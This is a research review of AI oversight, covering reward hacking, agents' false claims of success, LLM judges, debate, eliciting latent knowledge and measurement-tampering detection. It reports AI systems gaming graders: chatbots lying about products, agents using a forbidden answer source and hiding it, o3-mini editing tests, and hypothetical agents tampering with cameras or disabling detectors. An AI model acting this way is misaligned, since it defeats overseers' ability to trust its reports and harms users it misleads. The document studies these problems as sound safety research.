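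Rogero also finds conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. On one benchmark, more capable models cheated less, while two other sources reported that they cheated more, each with an exception for one company's models. More capable models can use new exploits, but they can also complete tasks honestly more easily, which leaves them fewer failures to hide.

### Experiments that change the grader during training

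The most direct test would train the same agent twice under the same scoring rule, changing only what the grader sees. Such experiments appear scarce. Two 2024 papers provide background. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on the approval of people with limited time could make it better at misleading them. Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, investigated whether models that learn to game simple tasks go on to tamper with their own reward. More recent studies change the grader, but they usually change more than what it sees.

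The work by Liang and colleagues comes closest to testing the argument directly. Their chatbot could see a table of features for three products, while the customer could see only what the chatbot said about them. A larger language model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. In one version of training, it chose right after the shopping decision, and in the other, it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out.

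Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. They also converted the customer's satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. For the model Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the results were:

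| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Actual value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning part of the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false claims. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution. The other chatbot correctly said that none did.

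The later feedback helped even though the customer still saw less than the chatbot. The customer only needed to learn something about the outcome that the chatbot's words could not change. The outcome did not have to be real, and a language model simulated it. Even when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated it, the average value to the customer was positive, at 0.12.

In a follow-up study, 200 people initially rated their conversations with the two kinds of chatbot almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. After learning whether the product they had bought met their requirement, buyers wanted to return it in 64% of cases with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. The initial ratings therefore barely reflected a large difference in the quality of the advice. The chatbots were small, held short conversations and used no tools,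 so the experiment supports the argument but does not show how strong the effect would be for an agent on a long task.

Li and colleagues trained agents that use tools. In one of their tasks, the agent answered questions by searching for information and also had access to a forbidden source of correct answers. An evaluator that saw only part of the episode gave the task reward. The researchers then tried to correct the resulting behaviour with monitors that read the whole record and reduced the agent's reward when they detected deception.

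The table shows how often each model used the forbidden source. The "verdict" monitor judged whether the agent had been deceptive. The "critique" monitor had to quote its evidence, and a separate language model checked the accusation before the agent was penalized.

| Model | Before training | Task reward only | Fixed verdict monitor | Fixed critique monitor | Critique monitor trained alongside the agent |
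|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |

Before training, the agents almost never used the forbidden source. Training on the task reward alone made them use it almost every time, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell to zero, from between 16% and 33%. This is strong evidence that training can make a violation common if it earns reward, even when the model rarely tries it at first.

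It is weaker evidence about false reports. After training on the task reward alone, the agents passed off forbidden answers as the results of ordinary searches in only 5% to 15% of cases. They had learned to break the rule much more thoroughly than to lie about it. For Qwen3-4B, adding the fixed verdict monitor raised this concealment from 7% to 24%, and adding the fixed critique monitor raised it to 49%. Concealment did not rise consistently for the other two models.

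The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more, because each monitor added a penalty as well as a wider view. The comparison between the two critique monitors is cleaner, because both had the full record and checked accusations the same way. Only the one that kept learning eliminated the violations. The agents had already learned to use the forbidden source when monitoring began, so the fixed monitors might have done better if the researchers had used them from the start.

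*The Policy Cliff* (2025), drawing on earlier papers, describes a similar contrast in OpenAI's training of o3-mini on coding tasks. When a weak grader checked only how many tests passed, the model learned to edit the tests, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. A model trained with a strong grader that penalised this editing did not cheat. Because the strong grader both detected and penalised the editing, the result does not show how much detection alone would have achieved.

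### Models that pursue the grader's approval

So far the argument has treated training as trial and error. But if an agent has learned to think about its grader and infers that the grader reads only the closing report, it might make a false claim at its first opportunity, without any earlier reward for doing so. Such an agent would weaken the objection that false reports may never come up in training.

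OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, have tried to measure this tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

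Such reasoning is easy to spot when a model writes it down, but a model may also act on a belief that it never mentions. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs themselves. They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used the style:

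$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the style, $G_f$ means that the grader prefers it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer prefers the opposite. The gap is 1, or 100 percentage points, for a model that always follows the grader and −1 for one that always follows the developer. The two preferences need to conflict because otherwise a model that had merely learned to associate the style with approval would look like a reward-seeker.

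Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, but the gaps stayed comparatively small when the documents set the user, the developer and a fictional European law against one another without involving a grader. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

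To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit their rewards. The average gap was 86 points for a model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, but Redwood had judged that this model learned to exploit its rewards less strongly.

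Two further tests concerned honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its coding task without it. In the other, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. An early version of o3 behaved about the same whether the documents implied that graders reward honesty or completion at any cost. A late version was much more honest when the documents implied that graders reward honesty.

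These versions of o3 had not been through safety training, and the researchers planted the beliefs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to released models. If the tendency does carry over, it complicates the case for better-informed graders. In the coding example, a grader that reads the test log rewards honest reports over false ones, but a reward-seeking agent might learn to be honest only when it expects someone to read the log.

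## Scalable oversight: graders that see the record but cannot judge it

A grader can have an agent's whole record and still be unable to tell whether the agent's final report is true. Scalable oversight is the search for ways for people or weaker models to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably assess on their own. It addresses cases where access parity has given the grader the evidence but the grader lacks the time or skill to use it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues used the term more narrowly in 2016, for training an agent when a proper evaluation takes too many resources to run on every attempt.

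### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem. An overseer who rewards an agent's actions has to estimate the value of each action as accurately as the agent can. Christiano's example is an agent that should produce original art. The overseer sees a finished painting but may not know whether the agent copied it from a work the overseer has never seen, so the reward favours plagiarism if copying is easier than inventing.

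Access to the record sometimes lets the overseer detect a copied painting. If the agent looked up other paintings while it worked, the overseer can check which ones. But if the agent memorised a painting during training, the record may contain no trace of the source, and the overseer would have to elicit the agent's latent knowledge.

Arbital states the requirement more formally. An agent A chooses an action $y$, whose true value to the overseer is $U(y)$, and the overseer gives it a reward $B(y)$. The reward should be an "efficient" estimate relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict in which direction it is wrong. One way to write this is

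$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(y) - U(y) \mid \text{everything A knows}\big] = 0$$

for every action $y$ that A might choose. If this holds, the action that A expects to earn the most is also the one that A expects to be the most valuable. The overseer's estimates don't have to be accurate. A code reviewer whose scores vary at random gives the agent nothing to exploit, but a reviewer who never opens the last file in a project does, once the agent has learned where to put its faults.

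A smarter overseer can still fail to meet this condition, because the agent has thoughts while choosing its action that the overseer never has. In one of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An agent that hides a message in a picture knows the message is there, but the overseer, however clever, cannot distinguish that picture from a clean one and has to give both the same score.

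Training can widen the gap between agent and overseer, because over a huge number of examples the agent may pick up patterns that predict which actions work. The overseer could study the same examples, but Christiano saw no guarantee that it would learn everything the agent had. He later gave the example of an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer might see every bit that crosses an interface and learn almost nothing from it. If the overseer rewards the agent whenever no attack is detected, the agent can earn that reward by disabling the detector.

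The researcher Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give low scores to actions it did not understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an overseer with this policy would lose much of what makes a capable agent useful. If the overseer accepts a good track record in place of understanding, it is again judging by appearances. The overseer also can't cleanly separate the actions it understands from those it doesn't, since every action has some consequences that nobody has thought through.

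In a related exchange, another participant imagined an agent that searches for harmful plans with innocent explanations, and suggested lobbying and spy films as analogies. Dai pointed out that a lobbyist knows many details that the politician does not, and has more time to think. A spy has seen and done things that the counterintelligence officer never observes, and the officer has to divide attention among many suspects. In the training scheme they were discussing, by contrast, the overseer would see everything the agent sees and have more computing power. The other participant agreed that the analogies were imperfect, but the worry remained that nobody had a convincing account of why such an overseer would get good results.

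Dai's reply separates the lobbyist's advantage in information from the advantage in time, though the two usually occur together. Disclosure would remove only the information advantage, because a politician who received every document the lobbyist had read would still have to read them all.

### Paying the agent for an explanation

One response is to reward the agent for explaining its action. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a version that Christiano raised, in which the agent's reward is the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. The two parts conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

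Suppose a painting earns 1 if the overseer believes it is original and 0 if the overseer learns it is a copy. An explanation that reveals something relevant earns a bonus of 0.3. An agent that has copied a painting gets 1 for keeping quiet and 0.3 for confessing. Raising the bonus to 1.2 makes confessing the better choice, but then an agent that copies and confesses earns more than one that paints an original and has nothing to reveal. A comment on Arbital's page describes this second problem, in which an agent that gets the same reward for both its action and its explanation will choose actions that give it a lot to explain.

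### Language models as judges of false success

Advani's study of customer-service agents measures how badly judges can do with long records. It covers 9,876 runs on tau2-bench by eight model families in three domains. False successes, or failed runs in which the agent claims success, made up 45% of the 393 failures in the airline domain, 47% of the 895 in retail and 3% of the 442 in telecom. Across all domains, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

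Advani labelled each failed run by checking its closing message against two lists of phrases. The first contained claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and the second contained admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A run counted as a false success if its message matched only the first list and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. Human judgements agreed with the labels in 91.5% of the 200 labelled runs checked.

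Matching a phrase list does not show that a statement was false. If an agent issues a refund that company policy forbids and then says the refund "has been processed", the run fails and the message matches the first list, although the refund did happen. Some of the 616 false successes may therefore be true statements about the wrong action.

To test judges, Advani gave them about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that verdict. Advani converted these outputs into a suspicion score and evaluated it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

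Advani used five prompts. One showed the judge the full record, one removed the closing message, one added a checklist, one removed everything the agent had said, and one told the judge to go through the record turn by turn. Three of the five judges also received the full record together with the task's true specification, including the list of expected actions, which the agent never had.

| Judge | Full record | Best of the five prompts | Full record and true specification |
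|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.573 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

No combination exceeded 0.65. With about 200 runs, the margin of error on the best result is roughly 0.08 either way, but none of these judges was close to reliable. All five date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

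Advani concludes that judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it". But giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification along with the same record raised its score slightly, from 0.576 to 0.632. Advani also cut each tool result to 300 characters for the statistical detectors in the same study, and does not say whether the judges read the shortened text too. If they did, they failed partly because they could not see the full record.

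The paper's explanation is that confident language misleads judges. They gave honest failures much higher suspicion scores than false successes, although both kinds of run had failed. But this pattern appeared under all five prompts, including the one that hid the closing message and the one that removed all the agent's words, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation. The agent's actions may also look more like failure in an honest failure, for instance because it hands the customer over to a person.

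### What weak judging means for the reward

A grader's false-acceptance rate depends on how suspicious a run must look before the grader rejects it, so it cannot be read directly from an AUROC. Advani's deployment test gives a rough estimate. When the strongest judge flagged the 10% of runs it found most suspicious, it caught 13% of the false successes. A grader that rejected only those runs would have a false-acceptance rate of 87%. In the coding example, lying raises the agent's expected reward whenever that rate exceeds 20%.

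Advani trained a much simpler program, a classifier based on word frequencies in labelled records, and it did better than the language models, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of runs and 89% when it flagged 20%, although at 20% about seven in ten of the flagged runs were false alarms. The records therefore contained usable evidence that the language models missed.

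The classifier had learned from known outcomes what false success tends to look like, which differs from checking whether an agent did its job. Its AUROC fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. An agent in training could also learn to avoid the words the classifier relies on.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) also used known outcomes, but to improve the instructions of a language-model judge. A program repeatedly revised the instructions after comparing the judge's verdicts with the environment's reward. The paper then tested the final instructions, without further changes, on new tasks. On tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, a judge with 7 billion parameters passed 17.3% of failed runs when given generic instructions and 11.5% when given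 the revised ones.

Both rates are below the 20% threshold in the coding example, but they are not directly comparable with it because they cover all failed runs, including those in which the agent admitted failure. Those runs are easier to reject than confident false claims. The improvement rests on only three runs. Quinn and colleagues say that failures passed about half as often, but the reduction is closer to a third. Overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

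### The second benchmark and the telecom result

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps. Some agents there write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop, so their claims don't have to be labelled by searching for phrases. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a statement, 1,425 (75.8%) claimed success. The best judge had an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

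That second figure is weak evidence against the judges. The test contained no successful runs, so it compared failed runs that claimed success with failed runs that admitted failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would have given both groups high suspicion scores and could have had an AUROC near 0.5. The judges also saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, not the data the apps returned.

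The 3% rate in telecom may be more useful to a developer. In the airline and retail domains only the agent can change the system, but in telecom the simulated customer can also act and check what happened. If the agent says the phone is working, the customer may reply that it isn't. If this explains the low rate, a second party who can check the result may prevent false reports before any grader sees them.

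Advani treats this as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the study, it produced only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two domains in other ways. For instance, its tasks may lead agents to hand over to a person more often, and the phrase lists count a handover as an honest failure.

### Why judges did better on contest programming

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) reached a much more favourable view of language-model judges. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and left the tests in their working folder. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. The judge read the problem statement and the final program, but not the record of how the agent had produced it. It classified the program as a cheat, a partial shortcut or a legitimate attempt.

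On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors in judging the work of two coding agents. GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and GPT-4o missed one cheat. On the remaining nine problems, which had faulty or overly strict tests, GPT-5 missed two cheats and raised two false alarms. Both misses were on a problem with an incorrect test. The judge could not see the tests, so a program written to satisfy the incorrect one may have looked like an honest mistake.

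These results rest on very few cases. People confirmed 12 cheats among 308 submissions, and only about four of those were on clear problems, according to the study's breakdown by problem type. Reviewers examined the submissions that at least one detection method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a cheat that escaped every method would probably not count as a miss.

Even so, GPT-4o's general ability cannot explain the contrast with Advani's study, because both studies used the model. It was no better than chance at recognising false success in customer service, yet it missed only one cheat on the clear contest problems.

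The judge in *EvilGenie* only had to decide whether a program used an illegitimate method, while Advani's judges had to decide whether the agent had succeeded. More than a third of Claude Code's submissions on the clear problems in *EvilGenie* were legitimate but wrong, so the results might have been much worse if Gabor and colleagues had asked the judge which legitimate programs were correct.

The evidence is also easier to find in a contest program than in a customer service conversation. A list of expected answers, or a command that opens the test file, is visible in a short piece of code. In customer service, the decisive fact may be an action that the agent never took, or a refund of the wrong amount many turns earlier, so the judge has to work out what should have happened and compare that with what did. Contest judges also read no closing message in which the agent claimed success.

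Gabor and colleagues suspect that contest programming is easier to judge than work on larger programs with more complicated aims. They note that judges in an earlier benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, were substantially less accurate on repairs to real software projects than on contest problems. A good test would ask the same judges both questions about the same runs, and vary the length of the record separately from the type of fault.

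The customer-service judges saw far more of the agent's work than the contest judges did, but they could not tell which parts mattered.

### Debate

A second model could point out the parts of the record that matter. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The winner earns the reward, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors.

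Suppose a grader in the coding example has a test log of 10,000 lines that it cannot read. One debater argues that all 20 tests passed, and the other quotes the line that records a failure. A simple program can confirm that the line is in the log, so the grader only has to read the quotation. If all the tests passed, the second debater has no such line to quote.

This addresses a difficulty with explanations that the comment on Arbital's page raises. The Sudoku agent can show its full solution, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. If the picture does contain one, there can be a short proof of that. An opponent has a strong reason to supply this proof, while an agent rewarded for its own work has little reason to do so.

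In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Two language models that could read it argued for different answers, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and language-model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

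*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended tests of debate to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single model defend an assigned answer, right or wrong. When the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, judges also did better with debate than when answering alone. When the judges had the same material but less ability, debate had mixed results compared with answering alone.

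That last finding matters most for graders that already have the whole record. In the story experiments, the researchers put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding the text, and they could have removed that disadvantage by showing it. The evidence that debate can make up for a lack of skill is weaker.

Both studies mostly used debaters that had not been trained with reinforcement learning to win debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win, but not when a single model learned to persuade a judge without an opponent. This experiment also used stories that the judge could not read.

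Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), studied how often oversight succeeds as the overseen model becomes stronger than its overseer. They measured the gap in Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 15% in three other games. Even in debate, an overseer that fails about half the time would accept many false reports.

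### Checking a long computation by reading little of it

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) is a theoretical study of how little a judge needs to read if both debaters play well. It considers a long computation in which some steps call for human judgement. In the simplest version, one debater writes out all the steps and the other names a step that it believes is wrong. The judge checks only that step against the results it depends on, so it might need to examine just one step in a computation of 10,000.

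"Doubly efficient" means that both the verifier and the honest debater can do their parts with a reasonable amount of work. In the original proposal, an honest debater might have needed vastly more computing power than the task required. In the newer protocol, the honest debater's work grows roughly in line with the length of the computation, and it can still win against an opponent with far more computing power.

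The guarantee requires a task that breaks down into steps a person can judge correctly one at a time. When human judgements are uncertain, small changes in how likely a person is to give each answer must not greatly change the final result. Training must also produce debaters that play close to their best strategies, and the honest debater must be able to find the faulty step.

An agent's record may not meet these conditions. A grader can easily check the output of a test command at a particular line. But if the agent claims that a program's design will still work when the company has ten times as many customers, that claim may not divide into steps that anyone can judge separately.

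The requirement that the honest debater can find the fault is especially hard to meet. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater may, for example, split a false claim into 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the argument contains an error, but if it has to pick one claim at random, it will find the error only 1% of the time.

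*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a remedy. One debater, the prover, divides the main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to locate an error. The prover can then argue that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover doesn't know which claim is false either, it cannot reliably gain by challenging the estimates.

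In the example with 100 claims, the estimator could give each one a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent and the main claim needs all of them, the main claim's probability is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The argument then fails to establish the main claim, even though the estimator hasn't found which of the 100 claims is false.

The protocol assumes that an honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in these probabilities. The argument with 100 claims is unstable, because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability of the main claim from 37% to about 90%. An honest agent would have the same problem if it defended a large program by arguing that each of its 100 parts is correct. It would need a more stable argument, such as a test of the whole program, and some true claims may not have one.

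## Eliciting latent knowledge: what the agent knows and the record does not show

Debate can lead a grader to the decisive line in a record, but a record may have no such line, because an agent can work something out during a task and never write it down. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to train a model to report such knowledge when nobody can check its answers.

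### The diamond and the cameras

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. It is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge some of these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve.

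Many of the plans the agent considers are too intricate for people to follow. One plan might stop a thief and leave the diamond on its pedestal. Another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after the thief has taken it. The two predicted videos look the same, so people approve both.

The evaluators of the robot hand had a similar problem, but here the predictor has the missing information. To predict what the camera would show after the tampering, it had to work out the tampering's effects. The theft is so represented somewhere in its computation, even though the screen doesn't show it. Christiano and his co-authors call this latent knowledge.

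More cameras would expose some of the bad plans. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending a person to inspect the vault and write a report has the same weakness, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

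### Two reporters with the same score

The owners could instead give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on easy cases, such as break-ins where a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

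This training could produce either of two reporters. One is a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, while people think in categories such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator looks up where the diamond is and names the matching category.

A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. It says the diamond is safe whenever that person would think so.

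The two reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss on those cases. If people label 960 of 1,000 training cases correctly, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 960, so the mistakes favour the human simulator. Without the 40 mistakes, both reporters fit the data equally well, and nothing in the data determines which one training will produce.

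### Better labels and better judges

The developer can make it harder for a human simulator to match the labels by taking them from someone who knows more than the observer. In one of the report's scenarios, the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. A human operator exploits one of them and labels the case as tampering. An observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer.

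But a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses would answer correctly while still reasoning entirely with human concepts. Even after perfect results in training, it could miss an attack that relies on a property of transistors unknown to people.

Debate and related methods could extend what people understand. Christiano and his co-authors assume, for the sake of argument, that these methods work as well as possible, and still find a gap between what a network knows and what people can understand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may discover useful patterns with less computation than any process that also explains them to people. For example, a network that explains why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the folded shape. A reporter could then answer from the best understanding that people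 and their AI assistants can reach, and be wrong about anything beyond it. Better oversight lets the grader judge more cases, but the two reporters score the same on all of them.

The developer might also favour one reporter for reasons other than its answers. A penalty on complexity seems to favour the direct translator, which does not need a whole model of human reasoning. But as the predictor grows, translation may become more complicated while the human simulator stays the same size, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator.

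A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The report's counterexample to this method, which is less conclusive, is that the human simulator may still be faster if the training cases require little difficult inference.

The developer could also test the reporter's consistency by showing it two nearly identical break-ins, one with obvious tampering and one with invisible tampering. A reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering is probably predicting what people would notice. A more elaborate reporter of this kind might learn to keep its answers consistent, but that could take more computation than answering honestly.

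Christiano and his co-authors reject a method as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, so their counterexamples don't show that these methods would fail on real models. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The three would train many reporters in different ways if they had to handle a powerful system with little preparation, and they would treat a plan as suspect if any reporter indicated tampering.

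### What access parity leaves open

A coding agent's report can pose the same problem. Suppose the agent passes all 20 tests and reports that its program also works when two users save a file at the same moment. No test covers this case, and the agent's reasoning text does not mention it. But while the agent was writing the code, its network computed that one user's changes would be lost.

A grader with access parity still cannot tell whether the claim is true unless it can find the fault itself. If the grader accepts more than one in five false claims of this kind, the agent gets more reward for reporting what the grader would believe than for reporting what the agent knows.

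Nothing in the record contradicts such a claim, so it is not even a misreport.

The developer also has the network's weights, so it could add every number the network computed during the task to the record. The grader would then have the data that encode the agent's conclusion, but it would have to know what the numbers mean. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the numbers contain the information, but the grader cannot use it.

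### An overseer that knows what a computation knows

Almost three years before the vault report, Christiano proposed a standard for an overseer that would avoid this problem. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any computation slightly less powerful than itself. The system's beliefs are the answers it gives, while the computation's beliefs include whatever any reasonable method would ascribe to it. For example, if we assume a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its move which line of play it expects to succeed.

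To say what "better informed" means, Christiano takes the viewpoint of a person deciding whose estimates to trust. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for that person's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for the overseer's and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for the computation's. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

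where $\Phi$ is any suitably simple piece of information about the two sets of estimates. In the coding example, $X$ could be 1 if the program loses data when two users save at once and 0 if it does not. If the overseer estimates the chance of a loss at 10% and the agent's computation implies 70%, a person who learns both figures should still say 10%. If the person would move towards 70%, the agent has relevant knowledge that the overseer lacks.

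This is close to a formal version of knowledge parity, but it depends on whose viewpoint $\mathbb{E}$ represents. A debate that Alice judges is universal from Christiano's viewpoint only if he believes that she knows everything he knows. Christiano calls the definition preliminary and does not formally define which methods of ascribing beliefs count as reasonable.

The definition also does not supply an overseer that meets the standard. The candidates Christiano considered included debaters that share weights and activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) with the network they oversee. He thought none of his practical candidates would qualify without some further mechanism.

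One of his hard cases is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Only one entry is the forecast, but the others may encode accurate beliefs about the world. An overseer can learn from past results to trust the forecast. To learn everything the program knows, the overseer must also find out what the other entries mean, which is the same problem the vault's reporter has to solve.

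### Reports that need no latent knowledge

Many agent reports concern plain events, such as whether all 20 tests passed or whether the agent opened a file. The record already contains the answer, so checking these reports against it is easier than eliciting what the agent knows.

The developer can check even the claim about two users saving at once more simply, by writing a test in which two users do so. Such a test is equivalent to an extra camera. The argument against relying on cameras applies to systems capable enough to defeat every camera their owners can install, so another test may be enough for less capable agents.

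Other conclusions are harder to test. An agent that explores five possible causes of a fault may report that it dropped four because they looked unpromising. Rerunning the work might show whether any of those four caused the fault, but not whether the agent had noticed evidence for one of them.

The agent may also have no settled belief to report. Christiano and his co-authors do not formally define knowledge, but they look for cases in which a fact has observable effects, some feature of the model's computation tracks that fact, and the feature helps the model perform well. The vault example meets these conditions, because the predictor must represent the tampering to predict the video. A language model's remark that its code "will be easy to maintain" might meet none of them, in which case training the model to report its belief would have no clear target.

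Ascription universality requires the overseer to do at least as well as every set of beliefs that a reasonable method could ascribe to the agent, so it doesn't have to assume that the agent has one true set of beliefs. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that outputs alone do not determine an agent's beliefs. The observer first has to assume something about how rational the agent is, and different assumptions lead the observer to ascribe different beliefs. Christiano's approach can handle several sets of beliefs at once, but it still needs a way to exclude unreasonable assumptions.

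### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the vault problem experimentally, using four text datasets in which several measurements could all indicate success even though the intended outcome had not occurred. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples and did not train a model to tamper.

In one set, a short Python program represents the vault as a list that contains a diamond object. A protector and a robber change the list, and three checks then measure the greatest shine of any object in it, measure the greatest hardness, and test whether the list's printed form includes the word "Diamond". In a typical fake success, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness passes the hardness check, and altered code makes the other two checks give the expected results.

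The task was to distinguish real successes from fake ones without labels for the difficult examples. For training, Roger and colleagues provided 5,000 simple programs with reliable measurements and 20,000 difficult ones, of which 10% were fake successes and 40% were real successes. They first trained a model to predict the measurements, which was meant to make it represent the tampering. They then tried to extract that information from its activations.

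One of their methods relies on botched tampering, where some checks show a diamond and others do not. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate these inconsistent cases from simple ones in which they knew that nobody had tampered. They then applied it to cases where every measurement showed success. The probe will also detect successful tampering if the model's activations are similar to those for botched tampering.

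Four methods outperformed simple baselines on the diamond programs, but Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any came close to a classifier trained on the true answers. They write in one place that none did and in another that four did. On a set of stories about an AI system that might deceive its auditors, the probe for botched tampering did best but was far from perfect, while a classifier trained on the true answers was almost perfect. The model's activations therefore contained information that the probe failed to extract.

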